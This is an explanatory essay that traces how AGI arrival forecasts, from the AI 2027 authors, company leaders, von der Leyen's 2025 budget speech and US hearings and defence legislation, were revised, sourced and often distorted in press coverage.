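The first was implying that the authors had been confident about 2027, which the group attributed to the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Inc's headline began, "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". This presents a likely year as a prediction and one of the story's two endings as the forecast. The date is also wrong, because humanity survives beyond 2027 even in that ending. The Guardian's headline, "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", is more careful because it includes the word "possible", but the model forecasts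 when AI will advance, not when humanity will go extinct. The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left", although the authors say they cannot confidently predict a specific year.

The group also accused the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror of comparing different kinds of date. The 2027 in the title was roughly the authors' old mode, or most likely year. The new date was what the model produced when every input was set to its median value. That is not always close to the median forecast, which is the middle result of many runs with varying inputs. The delay is much shorter when both dates are of the same kind. In Toby Ord's copy of Kokotajlo's forecast, the median is 2030 and the mode is 2028.

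| | Before | After | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI | about 2027 | 2028 | about 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2 to 3 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3 to 4 years |
| As the press reported it | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

According to the group, the same four outlets had also presented Lifland's result as Kokotajlo's. The model's website lets visitors choose their own inputs, and at first it displayed Lifland's inputs. The articles were about Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was four years earlier than Lifland's. Part of the seven-year delay they reported was therefore the difference between the two men's forecasts, rather than a change in Kokotajlo's.

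Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept some responsibility. They call the comparison of modes and medians "tricky" because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". A reporter who read the title, foreword and story would have found only one year for superhuman AI, 2027. The supplement's main table gave medians, but only for the superhuman coder, and none was Kokotajlo's. A reporter would have had to do some searching to learn that his median for AGI had been 2028.

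The other two errors were easier to avoid, because the foreword described much of the scenario as guesswork and a note on the model's website identified whose inputs it showed. The authors have since added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first.

### The dates move earlier again

Three months later, the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported new dates for an "Automated Coder". They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033 respectively.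 They revised their forecasts mainly because AI had been improving at programming faster than they had expected.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates slightly earlier again in August.

| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
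| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They had also added a method that depends less on time horizons and starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that these programmers already worked twice as fast with AI, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The simple version assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. The fuller model gave similar dates whether it used this method, time horizons or company revenue. The authors found this somewhat encouraging, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs each time.

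They also compared real events with their original story, *AI 2027*, and estimated that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. The story's superhuman coder arrives after about 24 months. At the slower pace, it would take 27 to 34 months and arrive between July 2027 and February 2028.

Kokotajlo's median for a coding milestone was therefore in 2027 again, but this does not restore the original forecast, because the Automated Coder is defined differently from the superhuman coder, and neither is AGI. The August dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which may not hold. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training work during the year and that Anthropic paused selected research.

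The later date continued to circulate all the same. In October 2026, after both updates, an article was still reporting the move to 2034.

### "AGI 2027" in the State of AI Report

Nathan Benaich's annual review of AI, Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, came out on October 8, 2026, with nine predictions for the following year. Most of the predictions, listed in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), describe something people could check, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. One prediction is, in full, "AGI 2027." It has no definition, probability or explanation, and Benaich highlights three other predictions in his launch essay. This appears to be the forecast that Lee criticized in the Korean blog post.

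The prediction doesn't define AGI, so whether it comes true could depend on which definition is used. By Jensen Huang's standard, AGI had arrived in September, before Benaich published the prediction. The prediction would be much harder to satisfy under the LEAP panel's definition, which covers every primarily non-physical occupation. A similar problem arose with the report's 2025 prediction that AI agents would make a "meaningful scientific discovery". A year later, the report graded that prediction partly correct because people disagreed about how significant the reported discoveries were.

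The timing is unclear as well. The essay describes the predictions as covering the next 12 months, and the report will grade them in 2027. If the next edition also comes out in October, it will have to grade "AGI 2027" with more than two months of the year left.

A place on the list also doesn't mean that Benaich is nearly certain. Of the 69 predictions the report has graded since 2018, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. Someone who retells this one as "experts predict AGI in 2027" would be adding the claim that it came from experts, but wouldn't be omitting a definition or probability, because the prediction gives neither.

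## 2026: from company leaders to a European Commission speech

Like Benaich, company leaders often give dates for AGI without publishing any reasoning. They do so in interviews, podcasts and social media posts, and several of the dates they gave in 2024 and 2025 were 2026 or soon after. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference that AI would approach human reasoning "already next year". When a civil liberties group asked what this was based on, the Commission named three company leaders and one academic. Von der Leyen also mentioned an older forecast of 2050, which still has no known source.

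### What Musk, Amodei, Altman and Huang said

The blogger jessicata collects AI predictions every year and grades those that have come due. The 2025 collection shows that Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has kept predicting that superhuman AI is about a year away. In 2024 he said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he said "digital superintelligence", meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure". He sounded more certain in 2025, even though the milestone was harder. By October 2026 he was predicting on social media that AI would overtake the smartest humans that year or the next, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article about Demis Hassabis changing his position on AGI.

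Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said it was "quite likely" that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" would arrive in two to three years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) dates this forecast to the Davos meeting of January 2025, which puts the milestone between January 2027 and January 2028. Anthropic's 2025 submission to the White House used firmer wording, "we expect", and gave an earlier date of late 2026 or early 2027. Neither quotation contains the term AGI, but 程 reports Amodei's view as an AGI turning point in 2026 or 2027. This changes the milestone and drops the later part of the Davos range.

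Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said in 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. OpenAI's own forecast that year was more modest. It expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, though it said it could be wrong. Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI was already here, more than two years before the end of the period Altman had given.

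Huang made a similar claim but hedged it. When a podcast host asked how many years away AGI was, Huang said he thought it was now, then added that the chance of thousands of AI agents building a company like Nvidia on their own was still zero. 程 dates the podcast to September 6, 2026. Many people would expect AGI to be able to run a company, so the second remark makes Huang's claim fairly modest, and quoting only the first makes it much stronger.

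### Hassabis's estimate of October 2026

Demis Hassabis has given more estimates than the others, and they do not form a steady trend. In May 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) reported that he thought human-level AI might be just a few years away. In January 2025 he did not expect anyone to reach AGI that year, and *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025) described him as quick to criticize people who hype AI for business reasons. His later estimates are easier to compare as calendar years.

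| When Hassabis spoke | Estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2028 to 2030 |
| About 2025 | "maybe 50% chance" in the next five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by April 2031 |
| June 2026 | three to five years, give or take a year at most | June 2029 to June 2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

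The 50% comes from The Big Interview, a filmed conversation in which the interviewer suggested that AGI was five years away. Hassabis replied with a longer range, five to ten years, and a probability of 50%. He could have meant the chance that AGI arrives between five and ten years after the interview, or the chance that it arrives at any time within ten years.

The three estimates from 2026 appear in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report on how Hassabis's forecast shortened from "three to five years" to "two to three". Between June and October, the start of the range moved eight months earlier and the end 20 months earlier, and Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." However, the October range lies entirely inside the one from his first 2025 estimate, so compared with that estimate, AGI was closer mainly because time had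 passed. Kanchwala also found that news outlets disagreed about Hassabis's earlier figures, some of which were longer.

Hassabis expects AGI to be capable of original thought. He has proposed an "Einstein test", in which an AI learns only what people knew before one of Einstein's breakthroughs and must then make the breakthrough itself. Journalists give different accounts of which breakthrough he meant. In 程's version, the AI learns science up to 1901 and must produce Einstein's papers of 1905. In Kanchwala's, the AI's knowledge stops in 1911 and it must derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Either version requires much more than Huang's definition seems to. Hassabis put AGI two or three years away a month after Huang said it had arrived, but the two may not have disagreed about what AI could do.

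Retellings of the October interview made the estimate firmer. The headline of 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) says that Hassabis forecasts AGI "as early as 2028", the near end of his range, though the article's first paragraph adds 2029. 程 begins with a sentence in quotation marks saying that AGI will fully arrive within two to three years. Kanchwala's article directly quotes only two remarks about timing, "It's soon" and the one about updating, and neither contains a number. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) quotes the same two remarks in Ukrainian and says only that AGI "may" appear in two or three years.

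### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

All five men lead companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on, and an early date can help them attract investors, customers and engineers. Personal ambition could also bias a forecast. According to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, creating AGI is Hassabis's life's goal, and only a few companies, including Google, have the computing power to do it. Someone who has worked toward AGI for decades may want to believe it is near.

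The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can also see models months before the public does, and they know how much computing power the next ones will get. This should help them much more with forecasts for the next year or so than with forecasts for the next decade. Huang knows how many chips AI companies are ordering, but orders show what those companies expect rather than what their models will do.

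Outsiders usually can't check this private evidence, so they have to judge leaders partly by their track record. Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded overestimated AI, although the sample was not random and probably overrepresented bold claims.

Leaders' behavior provides some evidence that they believe the dates they give, though those dates could still be wrong. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The appeal may also advertise how powerful the labs' products are, but asking for a way to slow one's own business would be an unusual way to promote it.

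Some people with no AI company to promote also give fairly early dates, as Kokotajlo has done since leaving OpenAI. 程 reports that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, still put superintelligence five to ten years away. A company leader's commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that their date is wrong.

### "Already next year"

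In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, given on May 20, 2025, von der Leyen (2025) argued that the European Union needed a more flexible budget because about 90% of the current one was allocated in advance, following plans from 2019 and 2020. She cited AI, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves, as examples of what the planners could not have foreseen. When they negotiated that budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050," but "now we expect this to happen already next year."

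She argued that if experts' expectations had moved by decades during one budget, the next budget should leave room for surprises. That reasoning holds even if the 2026 forecast is wrong. In the next sentence she said it was "simply impossible" to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period.

The forecast has a year and a speaker but no probability, no definition of "human reasoning", and no standard for how close AI must come to "approach" it. The word "we" also makes the forecast sound like the Commission's official view.

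### The sources the Commission named

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked the Commission for the documents behind the line. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's Italian news article *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech*. It cited professional knowledge and scientific literature, and named Yoshua Bengio, Amodei, Huang and Altman. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The other three run companies with a financial interest in high expectations of AI, as L'Indipendente points out.

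One link in the reply carried a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. This suggests that someone at the Commission used ChatGPT to look for sources after the ICCL asked for them, in which case the named experts might not have been the basis of the speech. The tag doesn't prove this, because a speechwriter could have used ChatGPT in May, or an official could have used it later to find a page that the speechwriter had already read.

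The ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission had used generative AI in a public document without disclosing it. In RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a Commission spokesperson replied that staff use AI in their daily work, including an in-house tool, "but there is always human oversight". The spokesperson gave only this general defense and didn't say who found the link or when. A tagged link shows only that someone used ChatGPT to find a page, so L'Indipendente overstates the evidence when it says that the EU uses chatbots to write its official statements. In May 2026 the Ombudsman had three open inquiries about AI in the EU administration, all on other matters according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

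### Where 2050 might have come from

Neither L'Indipendente nor the scientists who later criticized the speech identified a source for the 2050 forecast. Some published forecasts fit. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median of 2050, and in early 2020, while the EU was still negotiating its budget, Metaculus users expected the first "weakly general" AI in about 2051. The 2016 and 2019 surveys of machine learning researchers fit less well because their dates were about ten years later. The LEAP panel's 2050 forecast came a year after the speech, so it cannot be the source.

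In an undated article, EIT Digital, an EU-backed innovation organization, says that some people expect machines to become more intelligent than humans a few years after 2030, "well before 2050". The article uses 2050 only for comparison, so it is not the source either. Von der Leyen may have been remembering a general impression that human-level AI was decades away.

The missing source matters because the line compares two forecasts. If 2050 came from a survey and 2026 from company leaders, much of the 24-year difference could come from asking different people about different milestones. In the AI Impacts surveys, which kept the milestone the same, the date moved by only 14 years between 2016 and 2023. The estimated chance of reaching it by 2027 was 10% in the 2023 survey. Von der Leyen may therefore have compared an old median with a new date that most researchers would have considered possible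 but unlikely.

### The open letter and the Commission's response

On November 10, 2025, the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement. More than 200 people had signed within a week. The signatories called the statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and dismissed its sources as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They named Amodei, Huang and Altman but not Bengio, although the ICCL had received a reply that named all four. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, quotes the letter at length.

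Bengio was the only source to whom the charge of marketing did not obviously apply. The signatories would have needed a different argument against citing him, such as that he was mistaken or that the Commission had misread his work. By leaving out his name, they made the Commission's evidence look more one-sided than it was. Their complaint about the other three was still fair, because executives' remarks do not replace independent evidence.

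CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that the signatories also stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That claim was too strong, because METR's time-horizon measurements from March 2025 were independent evidence of rapid progress. The Commission could have cited them, though they did not prove that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026.

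The Commission did not retract the statement. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year: "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested." The denial is compatible with the speech, since approaching human reasoning is not the same as reaching human-level AI. But the spokesperson did not address the year von der Leyen had given.

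Shrishak and Birhane, two critics of the speech, argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that such speculation also appears in EU policy. They quote the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". That passage gives no year, so it shows that the Commission took AGI seriously but not that the 2026 date influenced policy.

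### From "approach" to "reach" to superintelligence

Coverage of the letter made the statement the scientists were criticizing sound stronger. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported the claim that AI "would reach human-level reasoning by next year", but von der Leyen had said "approach", not "reach". Columnist Jason Walsh (2025) made the same change in *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that's a problem*, and asked, "Superintelligent AI? Really?" He also wrote that she had given the speech "last week", though she had given it six months earlier. A reader of his column in November 2025 would have thought she was predicting human-level reasoning within 14 months at most, when she had predicted that AI would approach it within 19 months at most.

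In *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, an article for the newspaper The National, Combs described the line as being about superintelligence. The word probably came from the letter, whose signatories criticized executives' claims about "superintelligence" and "AGI". But Combs quoted von der Leyen's words further down, so a careful reader could notice that she had not mentioned superintelligence.

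The 2050 date in von der Leyen's sentence also changed meaning as it spread. In her speech it was the old forecast that the Commission had given up, and a news report quoted her correctly. *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*, a short summary of that report posted by saubeidl, says her timeline contradicts a scientific consensus that AI is unlikely to match human intelligence before 2050. Surveys of AI researchers show no such consensus.

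### A think tank cites the speech

A few months after the speech, and before the letter, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations cited the line in *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*. The think tank wrote that rapid progress "has caught even senior policymakers off guard" and quoted von der Leyen as having "acknowledged" this, which makes her forecast sound like an admission of fact. It was trying to influence a foresight report that the Commission was preparing, so it was presenting the Commission's own forecast back to it as evidence. Someone who read both documents might count a single source for fast progress as two.

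In the next paragraph, the think tank says that almost 3,000 researchers surveyed by AI Impacts estimate that AI will be able to perform "most professional tasks" before 2035. This account does not match the 2023 survey's main results.

| | Centre for Future Generations | HLMI question in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Most professional tasks that humans do | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers |
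| Date | Before 2035 | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Researchers | Almost 3,000 | 1,714 of the 2,778 who took part |

A straight line between the survey's two dates gives only about a 25% chance before 2035. Researchers might have given an earlier date for "most professional tasks", an easier milestone, but AI Impacts did not ask about it in those words. In response to the closest question, about automating every occupation, researchers gave a 50% date of 2116. The 2035 date may be a loose summary of the survey's 39 narrower tasks, some of which researchers expected within a few years.

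The think tank asks the EU to test how tax, education and welfare systems would cope if half of knowledge work became automatable in three to five years, and says it is not predicting mass unemployment. A government could reasonably run such a test even if it considered that outcome unlikely. But the two sources the think tank cites are weak support for that timeline, since one is a forecast without evidence and the other is a survey with a much later date.

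### What AI could do by late 2026

In mathematics, AI did more than approach human reasoning in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

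In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in the previous 33 years. OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" in 2026 had been far too low.

AI also did well at medical diagnosis, a less formal kind of reasoning. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%.

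*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers can be verified and on open-ended tasks. Hassabis's 2025 benchmark for AGI is an open-ended task. He wanted a system that could "come up with a new Riemann hypothesis", and proving the existing one does not meet that standard.

Von der Leyen's forecast was nevertheless right on any ordinary reading of "approach", and too modest for mathematics, so the scientists were wrong to call it inaccurate. Their objection to its sources was stronger, because the Commission had relied heavily on people with something to sell, and later events could not improve the evidence it had in May 2025. The forecast's success also doesn't mean that every executive whose remarks pointed to 2026 was right. Musk had promised AI smarter than any human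 at anything by the end of that year "for sure", a much harder milestone than the one in the speech.

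## Arrival dates in United States hearings, reports and laws

Like von der Leyen's forecast, most AGI dates given to the American government appear only in speeches, interviews and submissions. In December 2025 Congress passed a law ordering the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, but the only dates in it are deadlines for officials.

| When | Who | Arrival date given | Used to argue for |
|---|---|---|---|
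| November 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | None | A government project to build AGI |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, writing to the White House | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Chip export controls, secure models, more electricity |
| March 2025 | Ben Buchanan, former adviser to President Biden | Quite likely by January 2029 | Biden's existing AI policies |
| March 2025 | Jim Mitre of RAND, testifying to lawmakers | Possibly "in the next few years" | Planning for AGI |
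| May 2025 | Vice President J. D. Vance | None | Caution about pausing AI alone |
| June 2025 | Jack Clark of Anthropic, testifying to a House committee | End of 2026 | A federal AI law |
| August 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser | None, but not soon | Competition between AI companies |
| December 2025 | Congress, in the annual defense act | None | A Pentagon committee on advanced AI |

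### A Manhattan Project without a date

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. The top recommendation in its annual report of November 19, 2024, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted multiyear government contracts for AI companies and national priority for the project.

The commission gave no arrival date in the recommendation and argued from rivalry with China instead. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report as calling the two countries "neck and neck" in important technologies. The commission therefore didn't have to defend a forecast, but its case still depended on timing, because a crash program makes much more sense if AGI is five years away than if it is fifty.

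The commission's definition of AGI would have made any date hard to interpret. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, the commission described AGI as at least equal to humans "across all cognitive domains", but also as able to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The first description fits human-level AI, while the second is closer to superintelligence.

Some journalists changed the proposal or added to it. Rinko (2024), in *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*, added that Altman and Musk thought the first AGI could arrive in 2025, a date readers could easily have taken as the reason for the commission's urgency. The Washington Times (2024) described the goal as AI that surpasses "anything China has created", which could fall far short of AGI. The Decoder's headline attributed the proposal to Congress, although its article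 correctly attributed it to the commission. The commission was still trying to persuade lawmakers in February 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners.

### Anthropic's forecast and the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a national AI plan should contain. In its March 6 reply, Anthropic (2025) forecast the arrival of "powerful AI", a term Amodei prefers to AGI. In a summary, Anthropic explained that such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could use every interface available to a person doing digital work.

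Anthropic cited Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* for the date. But the essay says that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might also take much longer. The submission presented this early possibility as an expectation and left out the possibility of a long delay. Amodei may have become more confident in the meantime, since his remarks at Davos in January were also firmer, but if so, the essay was the wrong source to cite.

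The date made six recommendations seem more urgent, including tighter controls on chip exports, better security for AI models and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Semafor reported that Amodei expected powerful AI to "reach consumers as early as next year". The report gave only the earliest date in Anthropic's range, and it described a public release, whereas Anthropic had predicted when such a system would first appear.

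The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave no date for AGI. Anthropic then wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its submission, such as faster permits for data centers and energy projects, but that strict export controls and transparency standards were still needed. The overlap is evidence that the two agreed, but it doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the plan, because the White House had received more than 10,000 responses and Trump already wanted to build more energy infrastructure. Nothing in the public record shows whether Anthropic's date changed anyone's mind.

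### Buchanan's forecast after leaving office

Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable AI would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency. He disliked the term AGI and doubted that a system able to do almost any cognitive task would arrive within about four years, although he expected something like it.

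Buchanan described this as following the lines on a graph and used it to defend the Biden administration's actions. He said that chip controls were a "robustly good thing" to do early because they gained time, and that the administration had been laying a foundation for its successors. When Klein pressed him for a fuller plan, he replied that expecting the technology soon was consistent with not knowing exactly what to do in 2027 or 2028.

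The Biden administration had first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so the interview cannot have caused that policy. Officials may have held a similar forecast at the time, but a later defense of the policy is weak evidence of their original reasons.

Klein's title, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", is much stronger than "quite likely". Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)* repeated the title and Buchanan's timing but defined AGI as AI able to handle virtually any cognitive task, which attached his date to the milestone he doubted. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* came closer to his milestone by calling it "transformative AI", but gave the date as before the end of the decade, up to about two years after the end of Trump's term.

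### Congressional testimony and Vance's reading

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND asked lawmakers what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million top programmers "in the next few years". The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as adding, "At RAND, we are planning for it." Mitre was describing a contingency, so citing his testimony as a forecast of AGI within a few years would add a probability he did not give.

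Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more definite in June 2025, when he told the House select committee on competition with China that the company expected truly transformative technology by the end of 2026. He also called for a federal law. His testimony put Anthropic's forecast in the congressional record, but it did not independently support the company's submission from three months earlier.

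Vance's comments are the best-known link between the White House and *AI 2027*. In May 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. The guest was Kokotajlo, so Vance almost certainly meant *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on. He did not endorse 2027 or give another year, and his argument about China would apply to almost any date.

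### Officials who rejected near dates

In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* (March 2025), Marcus disputed the near date in the Buchanan interview and thought Klein had neglected the opposing view. He also supposed that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, expected AGI soon, but Sacks publicly disputed that view five months later.

On August 9, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote on X that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. The leading model was supposed to improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but the best companies' models were performing about equally well. He called AGI overhyped and described competition between the companies as healthy, partly because it avoided centralized control. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that month that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction. Neither man gave a later date for AGI.

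Sacks's evidence bears more on who will build AGI than on when. Several companies can approach AGI at a similar pace, so close scores do not show that it is far away. The self-improvement he doubted also looks more plausible now. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

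By then the administration had adopted the word "superintelligence". On September 29, 2026, it announced a "super intelligence" executive order and an agreement with industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In November, on Trump's orders, the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts wanted the Pentagon to tell the public more about the office. The new name includes no arrival date for superintelligence and no claim that it has already arrived.

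The administration therefore favored light regulation both when its advisers dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent and when it talked about superintelligence. Its expectations about timing do not seem to have decided its policy, at least on regulation.

### What the defense act requires

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025, and Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) identifies it as Public Law 119-60. Section 1535 does create a committee on advanced AI. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), sets these deadlines:

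- The secretary of defense must establish the committee by April 1, 2026.
- It must meet at least once every three months.
- The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part.
- The section expires on December 31, 2027.

The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. They must write a policy for AI more advanced than any existing system, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI. They must also study what America's adversaries are doing and how commanders could override AI systems.

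None of these deadlines is a forecast of AGI, although someone skimming the section could mistake them for forecasts because they fall in 2026 and 2027. Congress told the committee to analyze AI's "forecasted trajectory" across "multiple time horizons". ARI, an advocacy group, describes this as analyzing AGI "trajectories and timelines". That is a fair paraphrase as long as readers understand that Congress required officials to produce the timelines and did not adopt one itself.

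Five months earlier, on July 31, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds had introduced a bill for a similar committee with the same deadlines. U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, and the text in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) also defined AGI. As Lawfare points out, the final law gives the committee a broader name and does not define AGI. Two officials could therefore forecast different events and both comply with the law. When lawmakers released the compromise bill in December, the headline of DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) still mentioned only AGI, though the article included "other advanced AI capabilities".

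The sequence of events alone cannot show whether an arrival date persuaded Congress to create the committee or whether rivalry with China would have been enough. Rounds introduced his bill after the commission's report, Anthropic's submission, and Mitre's and Clark's testimony, so any of them could have influenced it. Section 1535 mentions adversaries' pursuit of AGI, which fits the commission's concern about China, but it cites no report, witness or forecast.

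The deadlines suggest that Congress as a whole was not relying on Anthropic's date. If powerful AI arrived in late 2026, the committee would report after the event it was supposed to prepare for. Another part of the act allows even more time, giving the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). This is only weak evidence about what lawmakers believed, because they may have set slow deadlines to be realistic about how fast the Pentagon works.

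The committee's practical effect is uncertain too. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed, although the Pentagon did not have to announce it. It has no dedicated staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing and suggested that the committee focus on competition with China. Hegseth had argued for urgency in his January AI strategy memo, writing that "speed wins".

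In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan proposed going further in the next defense act. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". The Pentagon would assess whether to run its own secure project to build AGI, a more cautious step than the commission had recommended 19 months earlier. The amendment would also require a classified database of Chinese military AI programs, including "assessed capability timelines".

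Harrigan again gave no arrival date, but he defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts "across a wide variety of domains". This definition is easier to satisfy than the commission's "every task" standard. His amendment would also require the Pentagon to define several tiers of AGI, which could help officials avoid comparing dates for different milestones.

### "As soon as next year"

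On November 19, 2026, ten weeks before the committee's report was due, the military news site Defense One ran an article (Croxton, 2026) whose headline begins "I was seriously wrong" and continues "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". According to the line beneath it, AI is speeding up research, "potentially creating a runaway loop".

The headline properly presents 2027 as an early possibility by using "may" and "as soon as". But it omits how likely the experts think that is and whether their forecasts depend on anything. The quotation at the start shows that someone had changed their mind, without giving their name or new forecast.

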